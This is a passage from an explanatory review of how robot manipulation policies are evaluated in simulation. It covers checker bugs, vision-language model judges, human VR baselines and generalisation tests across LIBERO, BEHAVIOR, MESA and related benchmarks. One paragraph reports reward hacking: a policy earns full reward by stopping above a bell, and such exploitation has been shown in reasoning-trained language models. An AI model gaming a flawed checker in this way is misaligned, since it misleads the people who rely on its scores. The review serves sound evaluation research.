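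The toe requirement is defensible if the score is meant to show how well a policy copies its training data, since the scripted demonstrations always place the shoe that way and the policy had a chance to learn it. But it isn't defensible if the score is meant to show whether the policy follows instructions, because a person who asked for the shoe on the mat would have got what they wanted.

Evaluators can fix such a mismatch by changing either the checker or the instruction. In "handover block", some instructions tell the robot only to grab the red block with the left arm, while the checker also requires it to pass the block to the right arm and put it on a pad. Chen and colleagues changed the checker to count grasping the block as success when the instruction asks for nothing else. They could have completed the instruction instead, as they did for a task about ordering blocks by size. Their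 change makes the scoring fair, but those episodes now test grasping rather than a handover.

### Errors before the episode starts

Chen and colleagues checked seven benchmarks by hand and found 22 bugs. They plotted each object's path against the region the checker accepts, and watched the video only when something looked wrong. Nine of the bugs were mismatches between instructions, demonstrations and checkers. Six concerned how an episode starts, and seven made it hard to repeat an episode under the same conditions.

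A checker can be right about the intended task and still give a misleading score if the policy is given a different task. In LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered tasks, the program took an instruction from an old file name, so one policy was told to turn on a stove while the checker required the stove to be off. Fixing this bug raised the original policy's success rate on one group of tasks from 0.4% to 53.2%. That gain is much more important than the policy's move from last place to first, which Chen and colleagues stress, because all four versions were within about one point of one another both before and after the fix.

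In RoboCasa's "arrange drinkware" task, the objects could start on the same counter where they were supposed to end up, which made the task complete before the robot moved. After the task was fixed, π0.5's success rate fell from 20% to zero. Software versions can also affect a score. LIBERO did not specify a version of the MuJoCo engine, and different versions produced slightly different camera images. Reverting from version 3.8.1 to 3.3.2 raised π0.5's success rate on one task from 62% to 88%.

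The audit also identified four design limitations, which are weaknesses in benchmarks that work as their developers intended. One was the unrealistic object masses, and another was that checkers often don't test how an object reached its goal. In "put bottles dustbin", a robot could knock a bottle off the table and pass if it rolled into the bin. When Chen and colleagues required the gripper to be above the bin just before the bottle fell in, the success rate of the slow version of DP-Cache dropped from 28% to 22%, while the original policy's stayed at 24%.

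A third limitation was the use of a single cut-off. In "scan object", the robot has to line up a scanner with an object. With a tolerance of 25 mm, the original policy scored 31% and the faster ProbeFlow version 36%. With a tolerance of 50 mm, the original scored 58% and ProbeFlow 50%. The task instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, so a benchmark would be more informative if it published results for several.

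The fourth was that the simulator smoothed the policies' movements more than a real robot did. In one task, the simulated arm moved slightly more smoothly under ProbeFlow's jerky commands than under the original policy's. On a real robot, ProbeFlow's movements were 43% jerkier.

### Vision-language models as judges

Developers could show a video of the episode to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded, instead of writing a checker for every task. This would also work on real robots, where no program has access to the exact positions of objects. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and find that judgements that take less time and fewer resources to obtain usually provide weaker evidence that the robot did the task. They also note that benchmarks report the error rates of their checkers far less often than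 the success rates of policies.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well 13 models judge whether a recorded attempt at a task succeeded. It used 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, most of them with real robots. It scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77, so its error rates on successes and failures averaged 23%.

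Balanced accuracy matters here because ordinary accuracy can make a useless judge look good. RoboFAC-7B, a model trained to detect robot failures, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But failures made up 79.7% of the test examples, so a judge that always answered "failure" would have done almost as well. In FailBench's sample from the same source, the model labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

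The models did worst when success depended on a small detail of contact, such as whether a peg was fully in its hole. None scored above 0.60 on these assembly tasks. The researchers read the reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model they tested, and found that it often included doubts about a detail even though the final output was "success". In one episode, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but the model's output described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl.

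Part of the problem is that the decisive detail takes up little of the picture. When Gemini first picked out the relevant area and then judged a cropped video, its average rose from 0.77 to 0.80, and from 0.69 to 0.80 on one of the two simulated sources. The vision-language reviewer in SimAudit may have been so reliable partly because SimAudit points several cameras at the objects in question, and Song and colleagues count a defect only if the images show it clearly.

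Current models could score higher than the best balanced accuracy in FailBench, because the test's only OpenAI model was GPT-4o, from 2024, and it included no Claude model. But a model judge would have to improve a great deal to replace RoboTwin's checkers, despite the checkers' defects. For π0.5, whose episodes were split fairly evenly between successes and failures, the original checkers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.95 when measured against the repaired ones. This figure and FailBench's come from different episodes, and the repaired checkers may contain errors too, but the gap is large.

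The acceptable error rate also depends on how developers use the verdicts. Wan and colleagues argue that occasional errors tend to average out when developers use a checker only to compare finished policies, but can be much more harmful in training. Some developers use the simulator's success check as the only reward in reinforcement learning, so a policy can learn behavior that the checker wrongly accepts. With the original "click bell" checker, a policy could earn the full reward by stopping just above the bell. Researchers have demonstrated this kind of exploitation in language models trained on reasoning problems, but not yet in robot policies.

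## Human performance in virtual reality as a standard of comparison

Even with a perfect success checker, a success rate doesn't show how hard a task is. If a robot completes 12% of its attempts at tidying a bedroom, the robot may be clumsy, or the simulator may make the task nearly impossible for anyone. Having people try the same task in the same simulator can help settle which explanation is right. If they nearly always finish, the simulator probably isn't stopping the robot.

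People also enter simulators to record demonstrations for a policy to imitate. The same recording can serve as training data and as a reference for human performance, but training data should be clean and consistent, while a reference should include the failures and hesitations of the people it is meant to represent.

### BEHAVIOR's 500 headset demonstrations

For the 2021 version of BEHAVIOR, Srivastava and colleagues recorded five demonstrations of each of the 100 activities. Three began from exactly the same state, one used different objects and positions in the same house, and one took place in a different house. The 500 recordings total 758.5 minutes and average about a minute and a half each, though some activities took more than 11 minutes.

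According to Stanford's *The BEHAVIOR Dataset of Human Demonstrations in Virtual Reality*, five people made all the dataset's recordings. Each wore an eye-tracking headset and a waist tracker, and held two controllers. They used this equipment to move a two-handed humanoid avatar that AI agents can also use.

All 500 demonstrations are successful ones. They show that a person can complete every activity, but they give no human success rate.

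The human recordings were still useful because they were the only evidence that the activities were possible. Srivastava and colleagues trained the first AI agents by reinforcement learning on the 12 simplest activities, and the agents met none of the goal conditions when they controlled the body directly. The researchers then started the agents partway through a successful human demonstration. Most agents failed even when the person had been one second from finishing, and none succeeded from ten seconds away.

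The headset recordings were less successful as training data in an experiment with *iGibson 2.0*, the simulator behind this version of BEHAVIOR. The task was to lift a 50 kg cauldron onto a table. This takes about 490 newtons, and each simulated hand can exert at most 300, so the agent needs both hands. After training on 30 demonstrations, the policy failed at the full task. It succeeded in 46% of attempts when it took control three seconds before the end, and in 19% when it took control six seconds before the end. The developers suspected that people had used different strategies, which left the policy in situations that no demonstration covered.

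### Dividing by the human value

Srivastava and colleagues proposed six measures of efficiency to go with the Q-score: simulated time, the distance the body travels, the distance each hand moves while touching an object (one measure per hand), and two kinds of disarrangement. Kinematic disarrangement is how far the agent has displaced objects. Logical disarrangement counts changes of state, such as a stove being turned on. According to Stanford's documentation, moving an object counts as one change, no matter how many of its relations to other objects change.

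The raw values are hard to compare across activities, since 150 seconds might be quick for cleaning a carpet and slow for fetching a book. The researchers therefore express each one relative to the best human performance from the same starting state. Lower values are better on all six measures, so one way to write the ratio is

efficiency = best human value / agent's value

An agent that equals the best person scores 1. Suppose the task is to put three books on a shelf 2 metres away, and both the person and the agent finish it. These numbers are invented:

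| Measure | Best person | Agent | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated time | 60 s | 150 s | 0.40 |
| Distance travelled | 12 m | 16 m | 0.75 |
| Kinematic disarrangement | 6.5 m | 13 m | 0.50 |

The books have to move 6 metres in total, so even a perfect worker causes 6 metres of "disarrangement". The measure includes both a book carried to the shelf and a lamp knocked across the floor, without distinguishing between them. The human value is a rough estimate of how much movement the task needs, and it suggests that about half of the movement the agent caused was unnecessary. The result also depends on how the program calculates movement. If the agent moves a vase half a metre aside and later puts it back, a running total increases by 1 metre, but the difference between the first and last states is zero.

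These ratios make sense only for agents that get the job done. A robot that stands still travels no distance and disturbs nothing.

A ratio above 1 also needs careful interpretation, because the best recorded person may have worked inefficiently. In one recording that Srivastava and colleagues analysed, the demonstrator preferred to carry objects one at a time, which takes more time and adds distance. A robot that took all three books in a single 5-metre trip would score 12/5 = 2.4 for distance, mostly because of the demonstrator's habit.

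The BEHAVIOR Challenge later replaced the best human value with an average over 200 demonstrations per task. If the demonstrations of the book task took 60, 75 and 90 seconds, the agent's time efficiency would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. The average is less sensitive than the best value to one unusually fast person. But the 200 demonstrations start from different states than the test episodes, so the person and the agent no longer face exactly the same scene.

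The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge uses time, distance and hand movement only to break ties between equal Q-scores, and its rules don't list disarrangement. A robot that shelves books but knocks over a lamp is not penalized unless the goal includes the lamp. Human speed matters more through the time limit, which is 1.5 times the length of the average human demonstration. A robot that exceeds the limit fails, so any completed episode has a time efficiency of at least 1/1.5, or 0.67.

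### People and an agent in the same shop

BEHAVIOR's recordings lack a human success rate, but one is available for a simulated convenience store. *Sari Sandbox* (Gajo, Merales and colleagues, 2025) describes three store layouts with 250 grocery products, a self-checkout and an avatar that either a person in a headset or a program can control. An easy task is to find and pick up a box of cereal. An average task adds a trip to the checkout, for example to scan a bottle of soda. A difficult task might require reading the labels on two kinds of biscuit and scanning the one with less sugar.

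Twenty volunteers each had 15 minutes to practise in a playground scene and then received three easy, two average and two difficult tasks. The agent was built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general vision-language model from 2025. It processed images from the avatar's camera, planned a short sequence of movements, and then processed new images. It attempted only the easy tasks because the researchers had not designed it to check out or handle several items. They stopped an attempt and counted it as a failure if the agent got lost or took more than 45 minutes.

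| Tasks | Layout | Human time (s) | Human success (%) | Agent time (s) | Agent success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 47 | 88.9 | 780 | 68.6 |
| Easy | 2 | 73 | 100 | 660 | 45.1 |
| Easy | 3 | 61 | 93.3 | 420 | 33.3 |
| Average | 1 | 158 | 87.5 | – | – |
| Average | 2 | 106 | 100 | – | – |
| Average | 3 | 84 | 100 | – | – |
| Difficult | 1 | 76 | 100 | – | – |
| Difficult | 2 | 136 | 100 | – | – |
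| Difficult | 3 | 113 | 100 | – | – |

The human results make the agent's easier to interpret. In layout 3, the agent found and picked up the product in a third of its attempts, while people did so in 93%, so the store was not the main obstacle. However, the human rates are rough because the study evaluated only 108 human attempts in nine groups. With an average of 12 attempts per group, one failed attempt could lower a group's rate by about 8 points.

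The agent took 7 to 17 times as long as people did. Gajo and colleagues attribute this partly to the time the model needs to generate text. BEHAVIOR's simulated time would leave out that delay if the simulation paused while the model computed, but a person in a headset gets no such pause. The agent was quickest in the layout where it succeeded least, so its times are misleading without the success rates.

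Gajo and colleagues present the agent as an unoptimised proof of concept. Its model is old, so its performance is a poor guide to how current agents would do in the same shop.

### What a headset does to a person

The human times in Sari Sandbox partly measure how well people coped with the equipment. In layout 1, tasks of average difficulty took twice as long as difficult ones, mainly because people were unfamiliar with the barcode scanner and some difficult tasks didn't involve the checkout. The researchers also encouraged participants to think aloud, which may have slowed them. Some participants reported motion sickness, though Gajo and colleagues saw no direct effect on the results.

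Medical researchers have measured the loss of dexterity more directly with the Box and Block Test, which counts how many small blocks a person can move from one side of a box to the other in a minute. In *Comparison of virtual reality to physical box and blocks*, 14 young adults moved an average of 59 real blocks with the left hand and 60 with the right, but only 36 and 42 in virtual reality. Researchers could correct for this loss if it were proportionally the same for everyone, but the study found no significant correlation between a person's real and virtual scores. With 14 people, it could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

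Lack of touch is one likely cause. *Concurrent validity of an immersive virtual reality version*, a study of the same test with stroke patients, suggests that experience is another, because people who have played more video games tend to do better at virtual tasks. *Looking Ahead*, a review of a different test in which people arrange blocks into patterns, reports that they took longer and made more grasping motions in virtual reality, where they had to learn to grasp blocks that weren't physically there.

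In iGibson 2.0, people also became much clumsier than in real life and behaved unnaturally when they had to grasp objects by simulated physics alone, so the simulator has assisted grasping.

Although a headset handicaps people, their scores in virtual reality can still show that an agent performs worse than they do. The shoppers in Sari Sandbox beat the agent while wearing headsets, and would presumably have beaten it by more without them. But beating people in headsets doesn't show that an agent is as dexterous as a person. An agent that moved 45 virtual blocks in a minute would beat the young adults' virtual average but fall well short of their average with real blocks.

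### Whether the person and the agent do the same task

BEHAVIOR partly equalizes conditions, since people and agents can use the same avatar and scene, but they received different information. A person saw the goal written out in the headset, with each part of the text turning from red to green when it was done, and could ask the program to highlight the relevant objects. In the standard setup, the agents that Srivastava and colleagues trained received small camera images, 128 pixels on a side, with depth readings and data on their own posture. A person could also press a button to free a stuck simulated hand, an action that AI agents don't use.

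With this help, tests in a headset might sometimes overstate what people can do. They probably understate it for tasks that depend on dexterity. But in a task that consists mostly of searching the house for toys, a person who sees the toys highlighted might do better than someone looking for them in a real house. Researchers could remove this difference by giving both the same aids, or by recording people without them.

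People and agents also use different commands to move around. The room where a person wears the headset is usually much smaller than the virtual house, so people in iGibson 2.0 move between rooms with a touchpad. Sari Sandbox lets people teleport. Travel times therefore depend partly on the method of movement.

BEHAVIOR's five demonstrators, who included members of the research team, also can't represent people in general. Practised users are still a sensible choice for showing how well a task can be done in the simulator, because their experience reduces the handicap of the headset. The 20 volunteers in Sari Sandbox are a better sample of ordinary people, but they were still learning the controls after 15 minutes of practice.

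### From headsets to JoyLo

For the demonstrations in the 2025 and 2026 Challenges, BEHAVIOR's developers replaced the headset interface with JoyLo, a teleoperation rig that lets a person control the robot's body directly. The operator holds two game-console-style controllers attached to two toy-like robot arms and uses them to move the simulated robot's wheels, torso and arms.

The human reference now comes from a person operating a robot. The earlier headset avatar was not a realistic body, as Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge, so the times people achieved with it may be impossible for any real robot to match. JoyLo operators controlled a simulated version of an existing robot, the R1 Pro, and were limited by its reach and grippers. The policies in 2025 used the same robot. The 2026 rules let entrants use a different robot, in which case the human averages again come from a different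 body than the one the policy controls.

The purpose of the recordings has also changed. In 2021, Srivastava and colleagues described the recordings mainly as a source of human values for the efficiency measures. Stanford presented the new recordings mainly as training data when it announced the 2025 Challenge. It bought them from a company, Simovation, whose operators worked at a moderate, consistent speed, and it accepted only recordings without failed grasps, accidental collisions or jittery movements. The current procedure in Stanford's *Data Collection* includes replaying each recording and running an automatic quality check.

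This selection makes the recordings better suited to imitation than to comparison. The human average describes skilled operators on their good attempts, so it doesn't show how often they dropped something. It also isn't an upper limit, because the operators weren't trying to be fast, and a policy could beat their average time just by making the same movements more quickly. Since most entrants train on these recordings, a time close to the human average may only mean that the policy has copied the operators' pace.

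The choice of device also affects the human value. *A User Study on the Suitability of Teleoperation Interfaces* (2026) compared two ways of controlling a robot arm. People pushed buttons better with a virtual-reality controller but turned knobs better with a 3D mouse. *Pixel* (2026), which presents a wheeled household robot, compares several interfaces, including a headset with joysticks, a headset system that tracks the operator's body, and a "leader arm" whose movements the robot copies. The headset with joysticks gave the best overall balance of speed and preference, and body tracking came last. A headset can therefore still work well for operating a robot, but an agent's efficiency score might change if the organisers recorded the same people using another device.

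The Pixel team also had people do the tasks with their own bodies while wearing sensors. These people were substantially faster than any of the teleoperators, so a robot that matches the JoyLo average may still be much slower than a person doing the chore by hand.

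## The same task with different objects, scenes and instructions

A robot policy trained to pour may fail when just the jug, the cup or the kitchen changes, whereas a person who has practised pouring in virtual reality can usually do it again even when all three change. A policy's high score on one set of objects and scenes is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on others.

Within-task generalisation means doing a trained task with objects, scenes or instructions that did not appear in training. A researcher could change a pouring task in these ways:

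| Axis | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Object instance | A different cup |
| Object category | A vase instead of a cup |
| Position | The cup stands 20 cm further to the left |
| Scene | Another kitchen, with other lighting and surfaces |
| Camera | The camera looks from higher up |
| Wording | "Top up the cup" instead of "pour water into the cup" |
| Goal value | The cup should be 80% full instead of 40% |

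Whether an object, scene or instruction is new to a model depends on the model's training data. Many VLAs start from a model trained on internet images and text, and are then trained on large collections of robot recordings. If broccoli never appears in a benchmark's demonstrations, the model may still have been trained on photographs of it. In these tests, "new" therefore usually means absent from the benchmark's own training examples.

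### New combinations and new values

Suppose the demonstrations show a red cup in a white kitchen and a blue cup in a wooden kitchen. A red cup in the wooden kitchen is a new combination of familiar values, while a glass cup is a new value. Combinations matter because there are too many to demonstrate. Ten cups, ten kitchens and ten positions make 1,000 combinations, but ten demonstrations can show every cup, kitchen and position once.

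With a quantity such as distance, a new value can also lie inside or outside the training range. If the cup stood 30 to 50 cm from the robot in training, then 42 cm is inside the range even if no demonstration used exactly that distance. A policy can often reach the cup there by blending movements it has learned. A cup at 70 cm is outside the range, and reaching it may take an arm posture the policy has never produced.

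### Filling a cup to 40% or 80%

Goal values are harder to classify. If a robot has learned to fill a cup to 40%, it isn't obvious whether filling it to 80% is the same task. The objects, the grasp and the tilting movement stay the same, and only one number in the success check changes. A workable rule is that two requests belong to the same task if their goal conditions differ only in that number, which makes 40% and 80% the same task. The rule works less well at the extremes, because filling a cup to the brim requires unusual steadiness and filling it to 0% requires no pouring.

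A policy may still not have learned the general task. It may have learned unrelated movements for "forty percent" and "sixty percent", which would make "eighty percent" effectively a new task.

Gong, Huang and colleagues (2023) built this case into a benchmark, *ARNOLD*. In one of its eight tasks, a robot arm has to move 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the water from one cup to another. The amount must stay within 10 percentage points of the goal for two seconds, and the robot must spill less than 10% of the water. Training covers three of the four amounts, and a separate test uses the fourth. ARNOLD also has one test with new objects and one with new scenes, each with everything else kept familiar. VLMbench (2022) had already separated seen from unseen objects, but Gong and colleagues don't count it among the benchmarks that test generalisation systematically.

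The best of ARNOLD's original policies were versions of PerAct, which predicts where the hand should go and uses a motion planner to find the path. The table shows the standard version's success rates in percent. In the last column, the goal could be any value in a continuous range.

| Task | All familiar | New objects | New scenes | New goal value | Any goal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a bottle to a set height | 94 | 87 | 73 | 2 | 47 |
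| Pour out some of the water | 55 | 36 | 33 | 2 | 15 |
| Move water to another cup | 32 | 14 | 22 | 6 | 11 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 42 | 23 | 30 | 4 | 16 |

PerAct is older than today's VLAs, so these numbers are mainly of historical interest, but the pattern is still informative. New goal values lowered its scores far more than new objects or scenes did, even for lifting a bottle, which it did almost perfectly at familiar heights. Poor grasping does not explain this. When Gong and colleagues gave PerAct the correct grasp, its average rose from 42% to 55% with everything familiar, but only from 4% to 5% with new goal values.

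The last column looks better partly because of the tolerance. Each of the three trained amounts of water covers a window of 20 percentage points, so together they cover 60% of the range from empty to full. A policy that always moved the nearest trained amount would satisfy 60% of random requests without having learned the amounts in between. Asked for 47%, it would move 40% and pass. The same policy would fail every request for the amount left out of training, because the nearest trained amount is 20 points away. Gong and colleagues likewise attribute the higher scores for arbitrary values to interpolation between trained ones.

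### LIBERO's four suites

LIBERO, a widely reported benchmark, has four main suites of ten tasks each. In the Spatial suite, the robot picks up a black bowl from different places, such as next to a cookie box, and puts it on a plate. In the Object suite, it puts different groceries in a basket. The Goal suite keeps the same objects and layout but changes what the robot has to do, and the Long suite has tasks with more steps.

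These names describe how the tasks within a suite differ from one another, though they sound like tests of generalisation. Developers usually train a policy on demonstrations of the same tasks they test it on. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) reports that the objects start in regions only 2 to 5 cm wide, so the test mostly resamples situations from the training distribution. The best policies now succeed in more than 98% of episodes (Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, *MESA*).

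*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how such scores change when the episodes change. It evaluated ten VLAs trained on LIBERO under seven kinds of perturbation, applied one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the VLAs.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| External camera | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
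| Robot's starting posture | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues describe drops from 95% to below 30% under "modest perturbations". "Modest" understates some of the camera changes, which moved the camera up to twice as far away or swung it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees. A user who bolts the camera in place may never face this. Sensitivity to the arm's starting posture is more worrying, because a real arm will often start a task wherever the last one ended.

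A wrist camera made OpenVLA-OFT less sensitive to changes in the external camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external view, three policies with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of episodes. With both views blacked out, success rates fell to almost zero.

In the layout test, adding unfamiliar objects to the scene made little difference to several policies, but moving the target object lowered success sharply. Fei and colleagues conclude that the policies had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the objects.

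### How Fei and colleagues showed that policies ignore instructions

Rewriting the instructions lowered success by an average of 25 points, the second-smallest drop among the seven changes. Some rewrites were hard, such as calling a plate a "flat surface used for holding food". A policy could do well on the rewritten instructions because it understands language, picks out a few keywords, or makes little use of the instruction.

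To find out which, Fei and colleagues first gave the policies an empty instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on the Object suite. Next, they changed the target in both the instruction and the success check but left the scene as it was. A robot that had learned to put alphabet soup in the basket now had to put in the butter, which was also on the table. Success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the recordings the researchers examined, the robot still carried out its original task.

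A policy can succeed this way if each training scene goes with only one task, because it can then infer the task from the image. This doesn't work in the Goal suite, where the tasks share a scene. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99% of the Object tasks in the finished LIBERO-Plus benchmark but only 53% of the Goal tasks, which suggests that it does depend on the words when the scene fits several tasks. However, Fei and colleagues report that an empty instruction caused a significant drop only on the Long suite, which doesn't fit this explanation, because a policy without an instruction should have no way to tell the Goal tasks apart.

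The policies tested in LIBERO-Plus date from 2024 and 2025, and more varied training can improve such results. Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful examples with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, wording, image noise and added objects. Its success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 68% to 80% overall, and from 56% to 93% for camera changes. The new examples did not vary the robot's starting posture, and success on tests that changed it rose only from 22% to 30%. The extra training therefore helped most where it covered the kind of change being tested. It made the robot more useful, but the gains are better evidence that the training covered more conditions than that the robot can handle conditions outside its training.

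LIBERO-PRO, another altered version of LIBERO from October 2025, also changes objects, positions and instructions. Wilcox and colleagues criticise both LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus for relying on LIBERO's original training data, which encourage memorisation. They argue that most leading policies then score so low that the tests can hardly distinguish between them. This argument is too strong for LIBERO-Plus, where total scores ranged from 16% to 70% before the extra training. Low scores on LIBERO-PRO also need checking for software errors, such as the mistaken stove instruction that Chen and colleagues corrected.

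### Picking an object and picking the right one

If a robot is told to pick up an apple and ends with an empty gripper, it may have chosen the wrong object or fumbled the right one. Emukpere and colleagues designed a simple test to separate these causes. Five objects lie on a table: an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a large marker. The instruction names one of them, and the researchers record three results:

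- **Success:** the robot holds the named object at the end.
- **Grasp-anything:** the robot grasps some object at any point, right or wrong.
- **Reach:** the hand ends within 5 cm of the named object.

The policies were trained and tested with increasingly varied starting positions for the objects. In the easiest condition, each object started within its own 4 by 6 cm region, about the same as in LIBERO. In the hardest, objects could start anywhere in a 35 by 50 cm area. SmolVLA is a small VLA with 0.45 billion parameters, and π0.5 has 3.6 billion. The results are percentages of 100 episodes.

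| Policy | Object positions | Success | Grasp-anything | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 4 × 6 cm regions | 90 | 98 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 8 × 12 cm regions | 37 | 48 | 93 |
| SmolVLA | 12 × 16 cm regions | 41 | 50 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | Anywhere | 2 | 12 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 12 × 16 cm regions | 10 | 11 | 60 |
| π0.5 | Anywhere | 6 | 15 | 16 |

The most revealing experiment tested new pairings of objects and regions. Emukpere and colleagues placed each object in three of five small regions during training and tested it in the other two. Every object and region was familiar, and the distances were no harder. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 44% with familiar pairings to 0% with new ones. Its reach rate fell from 100% to 2%, but it still grasped some object in 31% of episodes, compared with 57% before. The policy had apparently learned to associate the word "apple" with certain places and could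 not find an apple elsewhere.

The other results give less support to the "robust skills" in the paper's title. With the medium-sized regions, SmolVLA nearly always reached the named object but picked it up in only about 40% of episodes, so most failures there were failures of grasping. With positions anywhere on the table, the policies rarely grasped anything. Emukpere and colleagues also tried a single object in a random position, which removed the need to choose, and SmolVLA still succeeded in only 15% of episodes, compared with 2% with five objects. Choosing the object therefore adds difficulty, but SmolVLA had not learned a robust grasp even without that choice.

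More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. When objects could be placed anywhere, increasing the demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 took SmolVLA from 2% to 1% and π0.5 from 4% to 6%. The π0.5 results may understate what the model can do, because its vision system was kept fixed and only the part that produces movements was trained.

### Changing one factor at a time

Wilcox and colleagues built MESA to test new positions, instances and categories separately. They trained seven kinds of policy on 100 demonstrations of each of 70 tabletop tasks, such as putting a fish in a pan. Every scene also contains the objects for other training tasks, so the picture alone isn't enough to determine which task the policy should do.

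This design also lets the program detect when a robot completes the wrong task. If S is the share of episodes in which the robot completes the right task and D the share in which it completes a wrong one instead, then the language-following rate is

L = S / (S + D)

The language-following rate measures how often the robot did the right task, out of the episodes in which it completed any task. The table gives success rates for π0 and π0.5 and the language-following rate for π0.5, all in percent.

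| Test | π0 success | π0.5 success | π0.5 language following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks | 43.1 | 62.8 | 87.6 |
| Target object in a new part of the table | 42.2 | 68.6 | 84.5 |
| New instance of a trained category | 34.0 | 55.4 | 76.9 |
| New object category | 11.6 | 26.4 | 44.1 |

The rows cover different tasks, which is why π0.5 appears to do better with objects in new places than in familiar ones. On the same ten tasks, it succeeded in 73.0% of episodes with objects in familiar places and about 4 points fewer with objects in new places. With new instances, its success rate on matched tasks fell from 65.6% to 55.4%. New categories have no matched comparison, so part of the much larger drop there may come from harder tasks.

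With new categories, π0.5 often moved competently but handled the wrong object. Its language-following rate implies that it completed a wrong task in about 33% of episodes with new categories, compared with about 9% on the trained tasks. More training data didn't help. π0.5 scored slightly higher on new categories, at 32.1%, when it was trained on 10 demonstrations per task instead of 100, and adding demonstrations of 736 other tasks lowered its score from 26.4% to 23.0%.

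These results are much better than those of Fei et al. and Emukpere et al. Even π0, one of the ten policies in LIBERO-Plus, did the right task in 80% of the episodes in which it completed any of MESA's trained tasks. This is probably because MESA's training scenes force a policy to use the instruction. But SmolVLA's training scenes, with five objects on every table, did too, and SmolVLA still associated each word with a few places. SmolVLA is a much smaller model and was trained on only five objects, and nobody has tested which of these differences matters most. New positions affected MESA's policies unequally. The score of GR00T N1.6, another VLA, fell from 46.0% to 23.2% on the same test that lowered π0.5's score so little.

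In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained on recordings of real robots rather than in the simulator, so every simulated scene was new to the policies. On 120 pick-and-place tasks, π0.5 had the highest success rate, at 28.0%. With vaguer instructions for the same tasks and scenes, its success rate fell to 15.3%. The researchers argue that wording should make no difference to a robot that has understood the task. This standard is demanding, since a vague instruction gives the robot less information and a person might ask what it meant. Still, the result shows that π0.5 used the instructions, which it could hardly have ignored because it had no memorised routine for these scenes.

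Yang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time in two easy tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting both a banana and a cube in a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 90% to 100% of episodes under four kinds of lighting change. It succeeded in 95% when objects were moved by up to 20 cm, but in only 62.5% when they were moved by up to 30 cm. It succeeded in 85% when the external camera was shifted and 60% when the wrist camera was shifted. This fits the LIBERO-Plus finding that a wrist camera can make up for a poor external view, since a policy that depends on the wrist camera will do worse when that camera moves. π0 succeeded in 7% of episodes or fewer in three of the four lighting conditions, so the paper's description of the policies as robust to lighting does not hold for π0.

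*ToyBlocks*, announced by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2026, limits variation further. It has only a robot arm and a table of blocks, some with letters or pictures on their faces. To spell a word, the robot may have to turn a block over to find the letter it needs. Researchers can control the training demonstrations as well as the tests. For example, they can generate more demonstrations of turning blocks over, then test the robot on tasks kept out of training.

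PyTorchKR's *ToyBlocks* (2026), a summary for Korean developers, explains how the data separate two sources of difficulty. Some types of block never appear in training. Whether or not their type is new, blocks can start with their letters readable, in need of flipping, or at random angles. A policy that fails only with new blocks probably has trouble recognising them, while one that fails whenever blocks need flipping probably has trouble with the movement. Researchers can also replace either the planning model or the movement model with a reference version to see which one causes the failures.

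Individual movements succeeded in 81% of trials on a real arm, according to WATTBA's *Ai2 geeft open oefenwereld voor robots vrij* (2026), a Dutch news report. PyTorchKR reports 15 successes in 30 attempts at complete tasks under the easy condition. Ai2 kept only successful demonstrations for training, which excluded more of those with difficult starting positions. This bias could affect results under the harder conditions.

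### Factors that interact

Changing one factor at a time shows which changes a policy can handle, but a new kitchen changes several at once. Suppose a policy succeeds at a rate s₀ in the original episodes, s₁ after one change and s₂ after another. If each change lowered success by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the success rate with both would be

s₁₂ = s₁ · s₂ / s₀

Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes. Their covariance-based measure is negative exactly when the success rate with both changes is below the value given by this formula. The expected values below use the policy's original LIBERO score of 97.1% as s₀.

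| Changes | Each alone (%) | Expected together (%) | Measured together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and lighting | 85.8 and 82.1 | 73 | 67 |
| Background and camera | 85.8 and 57.3 | 51 | 38 |
| Background and image noise | 85.8 and 71.5 | 63 | 51 |
| Camera and starting posture | 57.3 and 39.1 | 23 | 19 |

All 15 pairs were below the expected value, and the difference was statistically significant for 12. A new background seemed to have little effect by itself, but it removed about a third of the remaining successes when the camera had also moved. Perhaps the policy used familiar surfaces to locate objects from an unfamiliar angle. Multiplying the results of single-factor tests would overestimate the policy's success in a new kitchen.

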